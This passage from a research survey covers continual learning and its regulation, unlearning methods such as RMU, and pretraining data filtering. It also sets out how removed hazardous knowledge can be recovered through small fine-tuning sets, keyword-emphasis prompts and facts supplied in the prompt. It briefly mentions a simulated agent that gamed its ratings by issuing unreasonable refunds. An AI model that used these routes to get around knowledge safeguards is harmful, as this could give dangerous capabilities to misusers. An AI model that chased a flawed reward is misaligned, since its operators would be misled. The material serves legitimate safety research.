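The model's behaviour can change even though the file does not, because users get answers from W and the evaluators tested Ŵ. Liu, Lu and colleagues state that the release's test results do not carry over to the updated model. The file still provides a fixed reference point, from which anyone can measure the update and to which the operator can return. Matching codes do not ensure that the model works. In one experiment, the researchers took a training run that had gone badly wrong and forced its weights back into their cells. Every weight was then within bounds, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was about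 two million, compared with below 30 for a working model. Successful updates also had side effects. Over one cycle of six updates, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 13.7 points.

The paper divides its argument that a released file can keep learning into eight steps. The first three are that the cells contain working versions of the model, that anyone can check whether the weights have stayed inside them, and that the training method keeps them there by construction. The next three are that the cells have space for new facts, that the model can use those facts and not just recite them, and that a developer can roughly estimate how much will fit. The seventh is that an operator can renew a file that has filled up. The eighth is that renewal can continue without limit, which the paper leaves open.

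Renewal is necessary because each update starts from where the last one left the weights, which is often closer to an edge. The average room after k updates is roughly

r_k ≈ r₀·β^k,

with β between 0.78 and 0.85 in the 1.7-billion-parameter models. If β is 0.8, a third of the room is left after five updates. Liu, Lu and colleagues estimate that a model of this size can absorb only 2.3 to 3.4 times as much over its lifetime as in its first update, although one published release did better than their formula predicts. The model gradually loses the ability to learn while continuing to pass every check on its codes.

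To renew the file, the operator rounds the updated weights to new codes and scales, which restores the room for further updates. This lowered average benchmark accuracy by only 0.8 points. But the scales grew by a third over nine renewals in one sequence and did not level off, so it is unclear whether the process would eventually stabilise or fail. Each renewal also produces a new file that needs its own sign-off. The method is useful for auditing and undoing updates, but the updates still need testing.

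### Planned changes to medical devices

Regulators of medical devices faced this problem before developers of chatbots did. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on the subject in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that all AI devices then on the market had "locked" algorithms, which, unlike adaptive ones, cannot change over time. A manufacturer could retrain its software and release a new version, but it generally had to make a new submission to the agency if the change might significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

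Congress created an alternative in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the main law on drugs and devices. A manufacturer can now submit a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without asking again. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan may cover updates that people carry out and updates that software applies automatically, which the agency calls "continuous learning". It should have three parts:

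- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version, and sets the pass mark in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Suppose a company sells software that assesses photographs of skin lesions and wants to retrain it for new phone cameras. The plan would name that change, specify the test photographs and state the lowest acceptable accuracy. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a January webinar, officials explained that the company must then check, for each update, that the plan describes the change and that the company has followed the plan's methods and met its performance targets. If either check fails, for example because the retrained software misses its accuracy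 target, the company has to assess the change under the ordinary rules and will usually need a new submission.

A further rule limits gradual drift. Many makers bring devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. Otherwise, a series of small changes, each acceptable when compared with the last, could produce a device very different from any the FDA had reviewed.

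These plans are optional, and the guidance is not legally binding. The agency reissued it in final form in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025). The approach suits a device with one measurable job. Setting a pass mark is much harder for a language model that answers open-ended questions, and the FDA is still working out how to regulate such models. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking for views on risk assessment, testing before release and monitoring afterwards for devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI was among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027.

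### Systems that keep learning under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also allows a system to learn after release if the provider has planned for it. The Act imposes its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, including many used in medicine and recruitment, which must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market. A "substantial modification" makes the system legally new and requires another assessment. Under Article 3(23), a modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

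Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, had them assessed at the start and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* includes algorithms that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Providers can therefore choose a broader initial assessment, which takes more work but allows more changes later.

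An approved update to one AI system can cause problems in another that relies on it. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider retrains it on data from more recent patients, as its plan allows, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. But the ratings now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse although nobody has changed it. Neither system, considered alone, has undergone a substantial modification.

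The Act is less useful for general-purpose assistants. These systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so regulators have no tested baseline to measure changes against. The shop's customer-service assistant would probably not count as high-risk, in which case these rules would not stop the shop from letting it learn.

The Act's timetable has also changed. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that the EU amended the Act on 8 July 2026. Under the dates lawmakers agreed in May, the high-risk rules will apply from late 2027 or 2028. In June the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification, so providers did not yet have official guidance on when retraining stops being routine and counts as a substantial modification.

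### The argument that fixed systems are unsafe

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, reject the idea that a system is safer because it stays the same. They discuss reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Developers commonly train a policy (the rule the system uses to choose actions), fix it at release and retrain it when performance has fallen too far. The researchers think this only postpones the problem.

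They begin with the fact that the world is more complex than any model of it. A system with limited capacity and a limited training period will rarely find the best possible policy, so a frozen policy will be wrong in some situations. The situations themselves also change, for four reasons:

- The system's own actions affect its surroundings. A recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of film may change what its users like.
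- Outside conditions shift with the seasons, the market or the wear on a machine.
- The operator's goals change, perhaps because of a new law.
- Events occur that were absent from training, including rare disasters that the system treats as impossible.

If the system still receives a reliable signal of how well it is doing, such as whether a customer completed a ride, freezing its weights prevents it from using that signal to correct its policy's shortcomings. Behdin and colleagues conclude that the best system in these conditions never stops learning. They illustrate this with a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. A fixed policy eventually failed as friction increased, but a system that kept learning maintained its performance.

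Cursor and Lyft have both built commercial systems that learn in use. Cursor's Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and each cycle of release and feedback takes one and a half to two hours. After Cursor adopted this kind of training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft introduced a system in 2021 that learns how to match drivers with passengers from the results of earlier matches. It brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue and shortened pickup times. Both systems do one narrow job, unlike a general-purpose assistant.

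Behdin and colleagues argue that a fixed policy will either degrade until it becomes dangerous or need human intervention, which has its own risks. They add that continual learning might let a system adapt to new safety rules without full retraining. They recommend that developers monitor such a system constantly and keep a fallback policy ready. Lyft alternated between its old and new policies in live use to compare them before the full launch.

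The argument is convincing about performance. A frozen assistant that recommends a drug regulators have since withdrawn is unsafe, even if it passed every test at release. Anyone who freezes a model therefore needs to watch for such failures and plan to replace it.

It is less convincing as an argument that learning in use is safer. The results from Cursor and Lyft measure acceptance, revenue and service, but they don't compare the harm done by fixed and learning systems. Behdin and colleagues also limit their claim to cases where the reward signal exists and can be trusted, which is often not true for language assistants. The simulated customer-service agent that started giving unreasonable refunds was following its ratings, and a programmer may accept a suggestion that contains a security flaw. Behdin and colleagues count human intervention as a weakness of fixed policies, but it also gives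 people a chance to notice that the signal is wrong.

A middle course is to retrain on a schedule and test each version before release. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining counts as adaptation, but object that people decide when and how it happens. For a system that could do serious harm, that human control is a good reason to prefer periodic retraining.

### How much a frozen model can still change

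A model's context can still change after its weights are frozen, so the value of freezing depends partly on how much a system can learn from text alone. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight ways of updating a system, most of them on Qwen3-8B, over sequences of tasks. Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, left the weights unchanged. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's standing instructions, and ACE maintains a written playbook of lessons from earlier attempts.

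The text-based methods learned quickly but often forgot. GEPA was the best of the eight at learning changed facts from Wikipedia, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 over the three updates. Evidently, a model with fixed weights can still forget when its instructions keep changing. In another test, the model read companies' annual reports one year at a time and predicted whether their share prices would rise. The useful signals were faint, and the model had to accumulate them over several years. Both text-based methods got worse at predicting future years, while one method that updated the weights reached about 62% accuracy, compared with roughly 50% for guessing. A developer who freezes the weights may therefore lose some kinds of learning that notes cannot replace.

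Notes worked better for agents. On three-step tasks in a copy of Gmail, an ACE playbook raised the success rate of a larger Qwen model from 32.4% to 46.5% with no change to its weights. This helps operators who want a frozen model to improve, but testing the model without its playbook would underestimate what the agent can do. The study used small models, so the ranking of methods may differ for the largest ones.

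Goemans and colleagues describe several other ways for a system to gain abilities while its weights stay fixed. One is to spend more computing power on each answer. Using a technique that combines many attempts at a problem, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters matched o3-mini, a much stronger reasoning model from OpenAI. Another is to build better software around the model. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. A third is to give the model something its testers never had, such as a government's classified data.

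These gains matter for certification because a developer cannot try every tool, dataset and computing budget before release. Goemans and colleagues suggest that evaluators ask what a person with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, since the absolute limit of its capabilities is increasingly hard to find. They still consider tests of the model itself necessary, but also recommend monitoring after release and rules for the complete systems that companies build on it.

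A sign-off could also cover more than the weights. CERRE proposes that the EU's guidance on substantial modifications consider new tools, revised standing instructions, changed filters and weaker human oversight alongside retraining. For the shop, this might mean a new check whenever someone lets the assistant issue refunds itself or replaces the software that selects old tickets. Repeating the check for every new ticket would be impractical, so anything the assistant picks up from its persistent memory would still go untested until the next check.

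## Unlearning: removing knowledge from a trained model

A frozen model keeps everything it learned in training, including any knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Unlearning changes the model's weights to remove selected knowledge. Researchers first developed it for privacy, so that a person who withdrew their data from a company could also have it removed from the company's models. A publisher might want the same for chapters of a book.

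When a developer must remove the influence of some training data, called the forget set, the unlearned model should ideally behave like one trained only on the remaining data. Exact unlearning achieves this, usually by retraining from scratch, but that is too expensive to repeat for a large language model. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead. Hazardous knowledge is harder to define as a forget set, because nobody can list every training document that contributed to it. The developer collects samples of the subject and hopes that the removal extends to the rest of the subject.

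### How RMU works

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, is still one of the most widely used approximate methods, according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026). It acts on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes to the next layer. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* sums up the idea as scrambling the activations on hazardous text while leaving them unchanged on everything else. The procedure has three steps:

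1. The developer chooses a layer partway through the model and draws a random direction u, a vector of length 1 that stays fixed from then on.
2. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model for reference.
3. Training adjusts the weights to minimize a loss with two parts:

   L = E_f ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α·E_r ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖².

Here h(x) is the chosen layer's activation for text x in the model being trained, and h₀(x) is the activation in the frozen copy. E_f averages over the forget set and E_r over the retain set. The forget loss, on the left, pulls the activations for all hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, c·u. The retain loss keeps the activations for other text where they were, and α sets its weight. The later layers were trained on activations that carry information about the text, so when they receive c·u they produce a guess or nonsense.

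The number c sets how far the activations must move. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) suggests that unlearning works when c is larger than the usual length of the activations on the forget set. The paper's variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the distance separately for each text as a multiple of the original activation's length.

### Gradient ascent and circuit breaking

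Gradient ascent is simpler than RMU and acts on the model's output. Ordinary training lowers −log p(x), which measures how badly the model predicts a text x, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set. RMU has a fixed target that the activations can reach, but −log p(x) can grow without limit, so the developer has to decide when to stop. Gradient ascent also penalizes every word in the forget set alike. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) attribute the general collapse that often follows to this uniform penalty, because the forget set is full of words such as "when" and "get" that the model needs for all kinds of text.

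Developers usually add a retain loss to limit the damage. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) describes one such method, LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested LLMU on Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell only from 65.5% to 59.5%, while the score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, fell from 7.33 to 1.00. CUT, a predecessor of RMU that steered activations towards those of a "novice" in the subject, reduced biology accuracy to 29.3% and the MT-Bench score only to 7.20.

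Circuit breaking also changes the activations for unwanted content, but it turns them at right angles to the original ones instead of toward a random target. This is meant to interrupt a harmful answer as the model produces it.

### What a low score means

Most tests of unlearning hazardous knowledge use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions, each with four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25% by guessing. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to or is closely related to dangerous knowledge, since a public list of the most dangerous facts would be a hazard.

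RMU does very well on this test. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that RMU cut Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. The model's score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But an average over 57 subjects can hide large drops in a few of them. In Li and colleagues' experiments with CUT, scores on virology and computer security dropped sharply, though college biology held up.

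A model can also score low on the forget set because the knowledge is hidden, or because general damage has left it unable to answer anything. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, first released in 2025, by briefly retraining unlearned models. They tested whether the forgetting could be reversed and whether it had also ruined performance on the retain set. The table gives an example of each combination, with percentage accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining. The forget set consisted of scientific abstracts and computer code.

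| Result | Method | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, limited damage | RMU at a low learning rate | 78.9 → 48.9 → 79.8 | 65.5 → 58.6 → 64.6 |
| Reversible, general collapse | Gradient ascent | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0 | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0 |
| Lasting, general collapse | Gradient ascent at six times the learning rate | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 |
| Apparently lasting, limited damage | Gradient ascent on selected weights, with a retain loss | 78.9 → 37.8 → 46.9 | 65.5 → 55.9 → 58.3 |

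Developers want lasting removal with limited damage. The last row gives an example, but Xu and colleagues found this result only when they withheld the forget set and retrained on part of the retain set. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

If a model fails to regain the removed knowledge after retraining, the unlearning has not necessarily succeeded. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports this problem in 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. After modest retraining, the RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on WMDP and the Adaptive RMU version regained 30. Versions with large changes to their general behaviour regained little, because they had already collapsed.

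Looking inside the model doesn't reliably show whether knowledge has been removed either. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, trained models to reply "forgot" when the prompt marked a fact as off limits. The correct answer could still be read from the middle layers and remained until the last layer, where the model switched to "forgot". When Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers from the intermediate layers of an RMU model, they did little better than chance at every layer, but the model quickly recovered its knowledge when they retrained it.

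### Relearning with little data

Relearning counts as evidence of surviving knowledge only when it takes very little data, because enough textbooks could teach the subject to any model. Łucki and colleagues retrained the RMU model on ten samples from the retain set, which contains material such as general biology and excludes the hazardous topics. Accuracy on the hazardous questions rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, close to the original model's 64.4%, and MMLU fell by less than two points. Ten texts on other topics could not have taught the model all those answers, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. A model that they had trained to refuse the same questions recovered to 57.0%, so by this measure unlearning was no harder to undo than ordinary safety training.

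*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) qualifies this result. It tested methods from the same family and found that a few samples related to the forget set fully restored the knowledge, while unrelated samples did not. The results probably differ partly because of what counted as unrelated in each study, since general biology is much closer to hazardous biology than an arbitrary web page is.

Xu and colleagues retrained a model on different kinds and amounts of data. Before retraining, 100 rounds of gradient ascent had reduced the model's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to zero. The table shows its accuracy on that set after retraining.

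| Amount of data, relative to the forget set | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

Training on a tenth of the forget set restored most of the lost accuracy, while training on the same amount of other data restored none of it. The gap narrowed with more data. The figures for unrelated data probably overstate how much specific knowledge returned, because this model had also lost its general abilities, and any working language model can predict a fair amount of an abstract or program it has never seen.

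Newer unlearning methods are still vulnerable to retraining. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method that beat seven others at making a model forget a few fictional authors, but the forgetting still weakened when the researchers retrained the model on the forget set. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) concludes that enough training eventually restores the knowledge whatever method was used, so methods should be compared by how long that takes. In its tests, training on indirect substitutes for the forgotten examples recovered far less than training on the examples themselves.

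*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests why the knowledge comes back so easily. Activations vary a lot along a few dominant directions and only slightly along many minor ones. Much of the change from standard RMU is along the dominant directions, where further training can easily reverse it. The proposed variant applies the forget loss only to the minor directions.

If a company keeps its weights private, its customers can use this route only if the company sells fine-tuning.

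### Recovery through the prompt

Changing the prompt alone can also bring some knowledge back. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each word of a question contributes to an answer y by deleting the word and seeing how the answer's probability changes:

C(xᵢ, y) = LP(x, y) − LP(x without xᵢ, y),

where LP is the average log probability of the words in the answer. A large positive value marks xᵢ as a key word. They compared these key words before and after unlearning in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using six unlearning methods. On questions about BBC news, the models still relied on roughly the same key words in 69.6% of the cases where they had kept the knowledge, but in only 35.4% of those where they had apparently forgotten it.

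This suggested that the models might have the answer but fail to connect it with the question. Zhang and colleagues therefore drew the models' attention to the key words in the prompt, without changing any weights. This recovered an average of 51.2% of the forgotten answers to the news questions, 30.7% for questions about the Harry Potter books and 54.4% for the hazardous biology questions in WMDP. Sampling several answers without emphasis recovered 33.8%, 15.3% and 31.3%.

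For RMU, the results were 9.5% for news, 14.3% for books and 63.4% for WMDP. The WMDP figure may be inflated, because the questions have only four options and the researchers tried several sets of key words, which gives a guessing model more chances to be right. They also found the key words using the original model, which an ordinary user of the unlearned model would not have. Even so, the results for news and books are hard to explain if RMU had removed the knowledge.

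Stronger unlearning reduced recovery but made the models more likely to give irrelevant or meaningless answers. RMU was less prone to collapse than the other methods, but it had trouble lowering the recovery rate further.

### Why perfect removal might not be enough

These failures all concern approximate methods, but Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even exact unlearning would not stop a model from producing forbidden content. Their example is a model that must not reason about tigers. It has learned that an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, that a big striped cat is a tiger, and that a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. The developer removes its knowledge of tigers exactly, so the model is the same as one that never read about them. But it still needs "cat", "big" and "striped" for permitted questions. If a user then writes in the prompt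 that a big striped cat is called a tiger, the model can reason about tigers as well as before.

Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". If M is the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and X̂ the forbidden questions, their claim is that

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

for a suitable prompt. No removal method can do better than a model that never had the knowledge, and that model is still vulnerable. Removing "striped" as well would protect against tigers but spoil the model's answers about zebras. Chemistry has the same structure, because a school pupil's essay and a dangerous recipe draw on many of the same facts. The developer therefore also has to filter what users ask and what the model answers, and Shumailov and colleagues expect such filters to be imperfect because the harm in a request often depends on its context. The argument does not apply to privacy, where the purpose is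 to remove a person's data from the model and a user who already has the data learns nothing new.

The logic is sound, but it doesn't show how much help the user gets. Defining a tiger takes one line, but describing a long laboratory procedure takes many pages, and a person who can write them already has most of what the model was supposed to withhold. A novice may not know which piece is missing, so unlearning could still protect against novices, at least when the model has no search tool that would find it for them.

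The argument also relies on the unlearned model's ability to learn about the forbidden subject from its context. Exact unlearning preserves this ability because it leaves the rest of the model intact, but an approximate method may damage it.

### Forgotten or damaged?

One of Xu and colleagues' experiments seems to contradict Shumailov and colleagues. When they put five demonstrations from the forget set in the context of the model that had scored zero on that set after gradient ascent, its accuracy rose to only 0.01%. Rewording the questions and using a known jailbreak prompt each gave 0.03%. Retraining on the forget set restored accuracy to 78.21%.

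The model had almost certainly been damaged. Xu and colleagues class it as a case of general collapse. Even with a slightly lower learning rate and the same 100 rounds, they found that accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, and the share of school mathematics problems solved fell from 39.6% to zero. The score on a common-sense test fell from 73.1% to 19.6%, about what guessing would give. A model in that state cannot use any demonstration, so its failure is weak evidence about whether context can restore knowledge to a working model. Łucki and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Stickland in which demonstrations and similar prompts did recover moderate amounts of knowledge from models unlearned with RMU and LLMU.

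A real counterexample would be a model that works well in general but cannot use the forgotten facts even when a user supplies them.

### When the user supplies the forgotten facts

In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) found such models while looking for a defect. They used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on the authors' profiles and then make it unlearn some of them, in this case 5%. Peng and colleagues gave each unlearned model a closed-book test and an open-book test with the correct answer in the prompt.

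All six unlearning methods tested made the models worse at the open-book test. On Gemma-2B-IT, a small model from Google, the drop ranged from 15.5% to 100%. In one example, the prompt stated that the author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi and then asked where she grew up. After unlearning with NPO, a method that treats the answers to be forgotten as examples of what not to write, the model answered Tokyo. After RMU, it produced gibberish, even though RMU had preserved its performance on other material.

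RMU's loss explains the gibberish. It scrambles the activations for text about the forgotten subject, and it makes no difference whether the model is recalling that text or reading it in the prompt. Peng and colleagues' fix is to add a third part to the loss:

L = L_forget + λ_r·L_retain + λ_c·L_context.

L_context is the average of KL(p(· | q, c) ‖ p₀(· | q, c)) over the forgotten questions q, each paired with a passage c that contains the answer. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The new term therefore trains the unlearned model, p, to answer as the original model, p₀, would when the passage is present. The forget loss still applies to the questions without the passage. The table gives the results for Gemma-2B-IT, where an AI judge scored answers from 0 to 1. The UNDIAL method trains the model towards altered answers.

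| Method | Closed-book, standard | Closed-book, with fix | Open-book, standard | Open-book, with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

On Qwen3-8B, the fix raised RMU's open-book score from 0.05 to 0.97. General performance hardly changed in either model. The rise in NPO's closed-book score shows that the fix undid a little of the forgetting, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that emphasizing context more strongly can weaken forgetting. Scores were lower when the passage was long or contained conflicting statements, but the fix still helped. The models had at most 8 billion parameters.

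For privacy and copyright, the fix is an improvement. If a company has removed a customer's records from its model, that customer should still be able to paste in a letter and ask for a summary. Some uses depend on the model's ability to relearn what was removed. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) made a model forget parts of Python programming so that it could play a beginner for human students to teach. The beginner had to be teachable, and further training on a coach's explanations brought back some of the knowledge.

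For hazardous knowledge, a developer may want the original defect as protection. A model that produces gibberish whenever a dangerous subject appears in its context cannot help someone who supplies their own documents, which is the route Shumailov and colleagues warned about. Peng and colleagues' fix would reopen that route, and they limit their proposal to benign material. But their results come from invented biographies, and the prompt experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that RMU blocks real hazardous knowledge less completely.

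The block also affects users who ask harmless questions. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that a single term from the forget set can make such models misbehave on an otherwise ordinary question. A hospital that asks for a summary of an infection-control report might get nonsense because the report names a virus from the forget set. Li and colleagues suggest giving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists, which would help the hospital only if it were approved. A developer who has to remove both a novelist's chapters and dangerous virology could also add the context term for the chapters and leave it out for the virology.

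## Keeping knowledge out during training

Ten samples of permitted text were enough to restore most of the knowledge that RMU had seemed to remove from Zephyr-7B. A developer can try to avoid this weakness through data filtering, which means removing documents on a dangerous subject from the pretraining data, the text a model learns from before any fine-tuning. Anyone who retrains the finished model then has to teach it the subject instead of just recovering knowledge it already has.

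Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most leading laboratories do basic filtering for safety. These filters often target material other than dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection of individual harms to future training. Companies have also published little about their methods. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that, of the developers they looked at who mentioned filtering for harmful content, none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result.

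### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues, who worked mainly at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. They wanted the filtered models to lack the knowledge tested by the biology questions in WMDP, which stand in for more dangerous facts. Their full filter works in three steps:

1. A language model reads 24,453 scientific documents on the subject and lists characteristic terms.
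2. Software searches every training document for those terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. This cheap step clears 91.58% of the pretraining documents.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, judges the rest and rescues those that use the terms innocently.

The full filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The simpler "strong" version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main pretraining stage and 9.36% from a shorter final stage of more specialized text. The "weak" version filtered the main stage the same way but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice to reach that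 total.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a second format, which never shows the model the options side by side and instead compares the probability it assigns to each one. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but somewhat higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles the activations for unwanted content. The researchers saw no overall loss from filtering on tests of common sense, reading and subjects other than biology.

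The larger difference appeared when they tried to put the knowledge back. They fine-tuned the models on the WMDP documents for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected only after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on the biology questions unchanged. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own files could therefore accidentally undo circuit breaking, but not the effect of filtering.

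Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier defences but not in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing time to reverse the safeguard costs less than $100 if a suitable dataset is available. O'Brien and colleagues expected the data to be harder to obtain than the computing time. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless substitute. On this view, the filter mainly protects against people who lack the documents.

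Filtering also seems to work better against some kinds of unwanted behaviour than others. Earlier researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so a filter can keep them out, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. They also tried adding false biology documents to the training data to confuse the model further, but this gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores.

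### When the missing text is in the prompt

A filtered model has normal reading skills, so Shumailov and colleagues' "ununlearning" argument should fully apply to it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers. An AI model wrote the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it.

The filtered models did well on the open-book version, which included the abstract. They lacked the facts but could use them when the prompt supplied them. Circuit breaking interfered with this ability, and models with both protections resisted answering even when the passage contained the answer. Combining the two methods also gave a stronger defense against prompts with 16 worked examples, where filtering alone had been weaker than circuit breaking.

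No tested defence withstood fine-tuning followed by the open-book test. This is unsurprising if each protection fails to a different attack, with fine-tuning weakening the circuit breaking and the passage in the test supplying the knowledge that filtering removed.

It is harder to say how much help such an attacker gains. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document for the model could also read it without the model. Their questions test whether a model can pick out a fact from an abstract. Combining many papers into a plan is a much harder and more worrying ability, which open-book scores don't measure. A company that keeps its weights private could make use of the same weakness by training one filtered model and giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

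### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents must either discard a long article because of one bad paragraph or keep the paragraph. Models can learn even from small fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through its English training text. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. In one version, unwanted tokens stay in the text, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them. Working with models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving the rest of biology.

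They measured the effect in computing power. Suppose an ordinary model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a prediction error L(C) on medical text. If a filtered model trained with C has the error ℓ, one finds the smaller amount C′ at which an ordinary model would do equally badly:

L(C′) = ℓ, slowdown = C / C′.

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with placeholders, meaning that the model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Its scores fell slightly in biology and stayed about the same in subjects outside biology and medicine. The slowdown also grew with model size, which suggests that filtering could work better in larger models.

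Models can relearn the missing knowledge through retraining. At 1.8 billion parameters, this took 13 times as many tokens after placeholder filtering as after RMU, but larger models needed less retraining, as a share of their original training, than smaller ones.

A model that knows nothing about medicine can still learn to recognize medical questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford found that, after the same refusal training, the model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. They think it learned the simple distinction between familiar and unfamiliar tokens. The model trained on filtered documents refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones. But token filtering made it harder to tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily allow one and refuse the other.

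These methods depend on correct labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks slightly suspicious, but that discards more useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' filter catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studies filtering for quality rather than safety, finds that sufficiently large models tolerate junk text and can extract useful information from very noisy data. This is a reason to filter less, but it also raises the concern that such models could learn from the few dangerous passages a filter misses.

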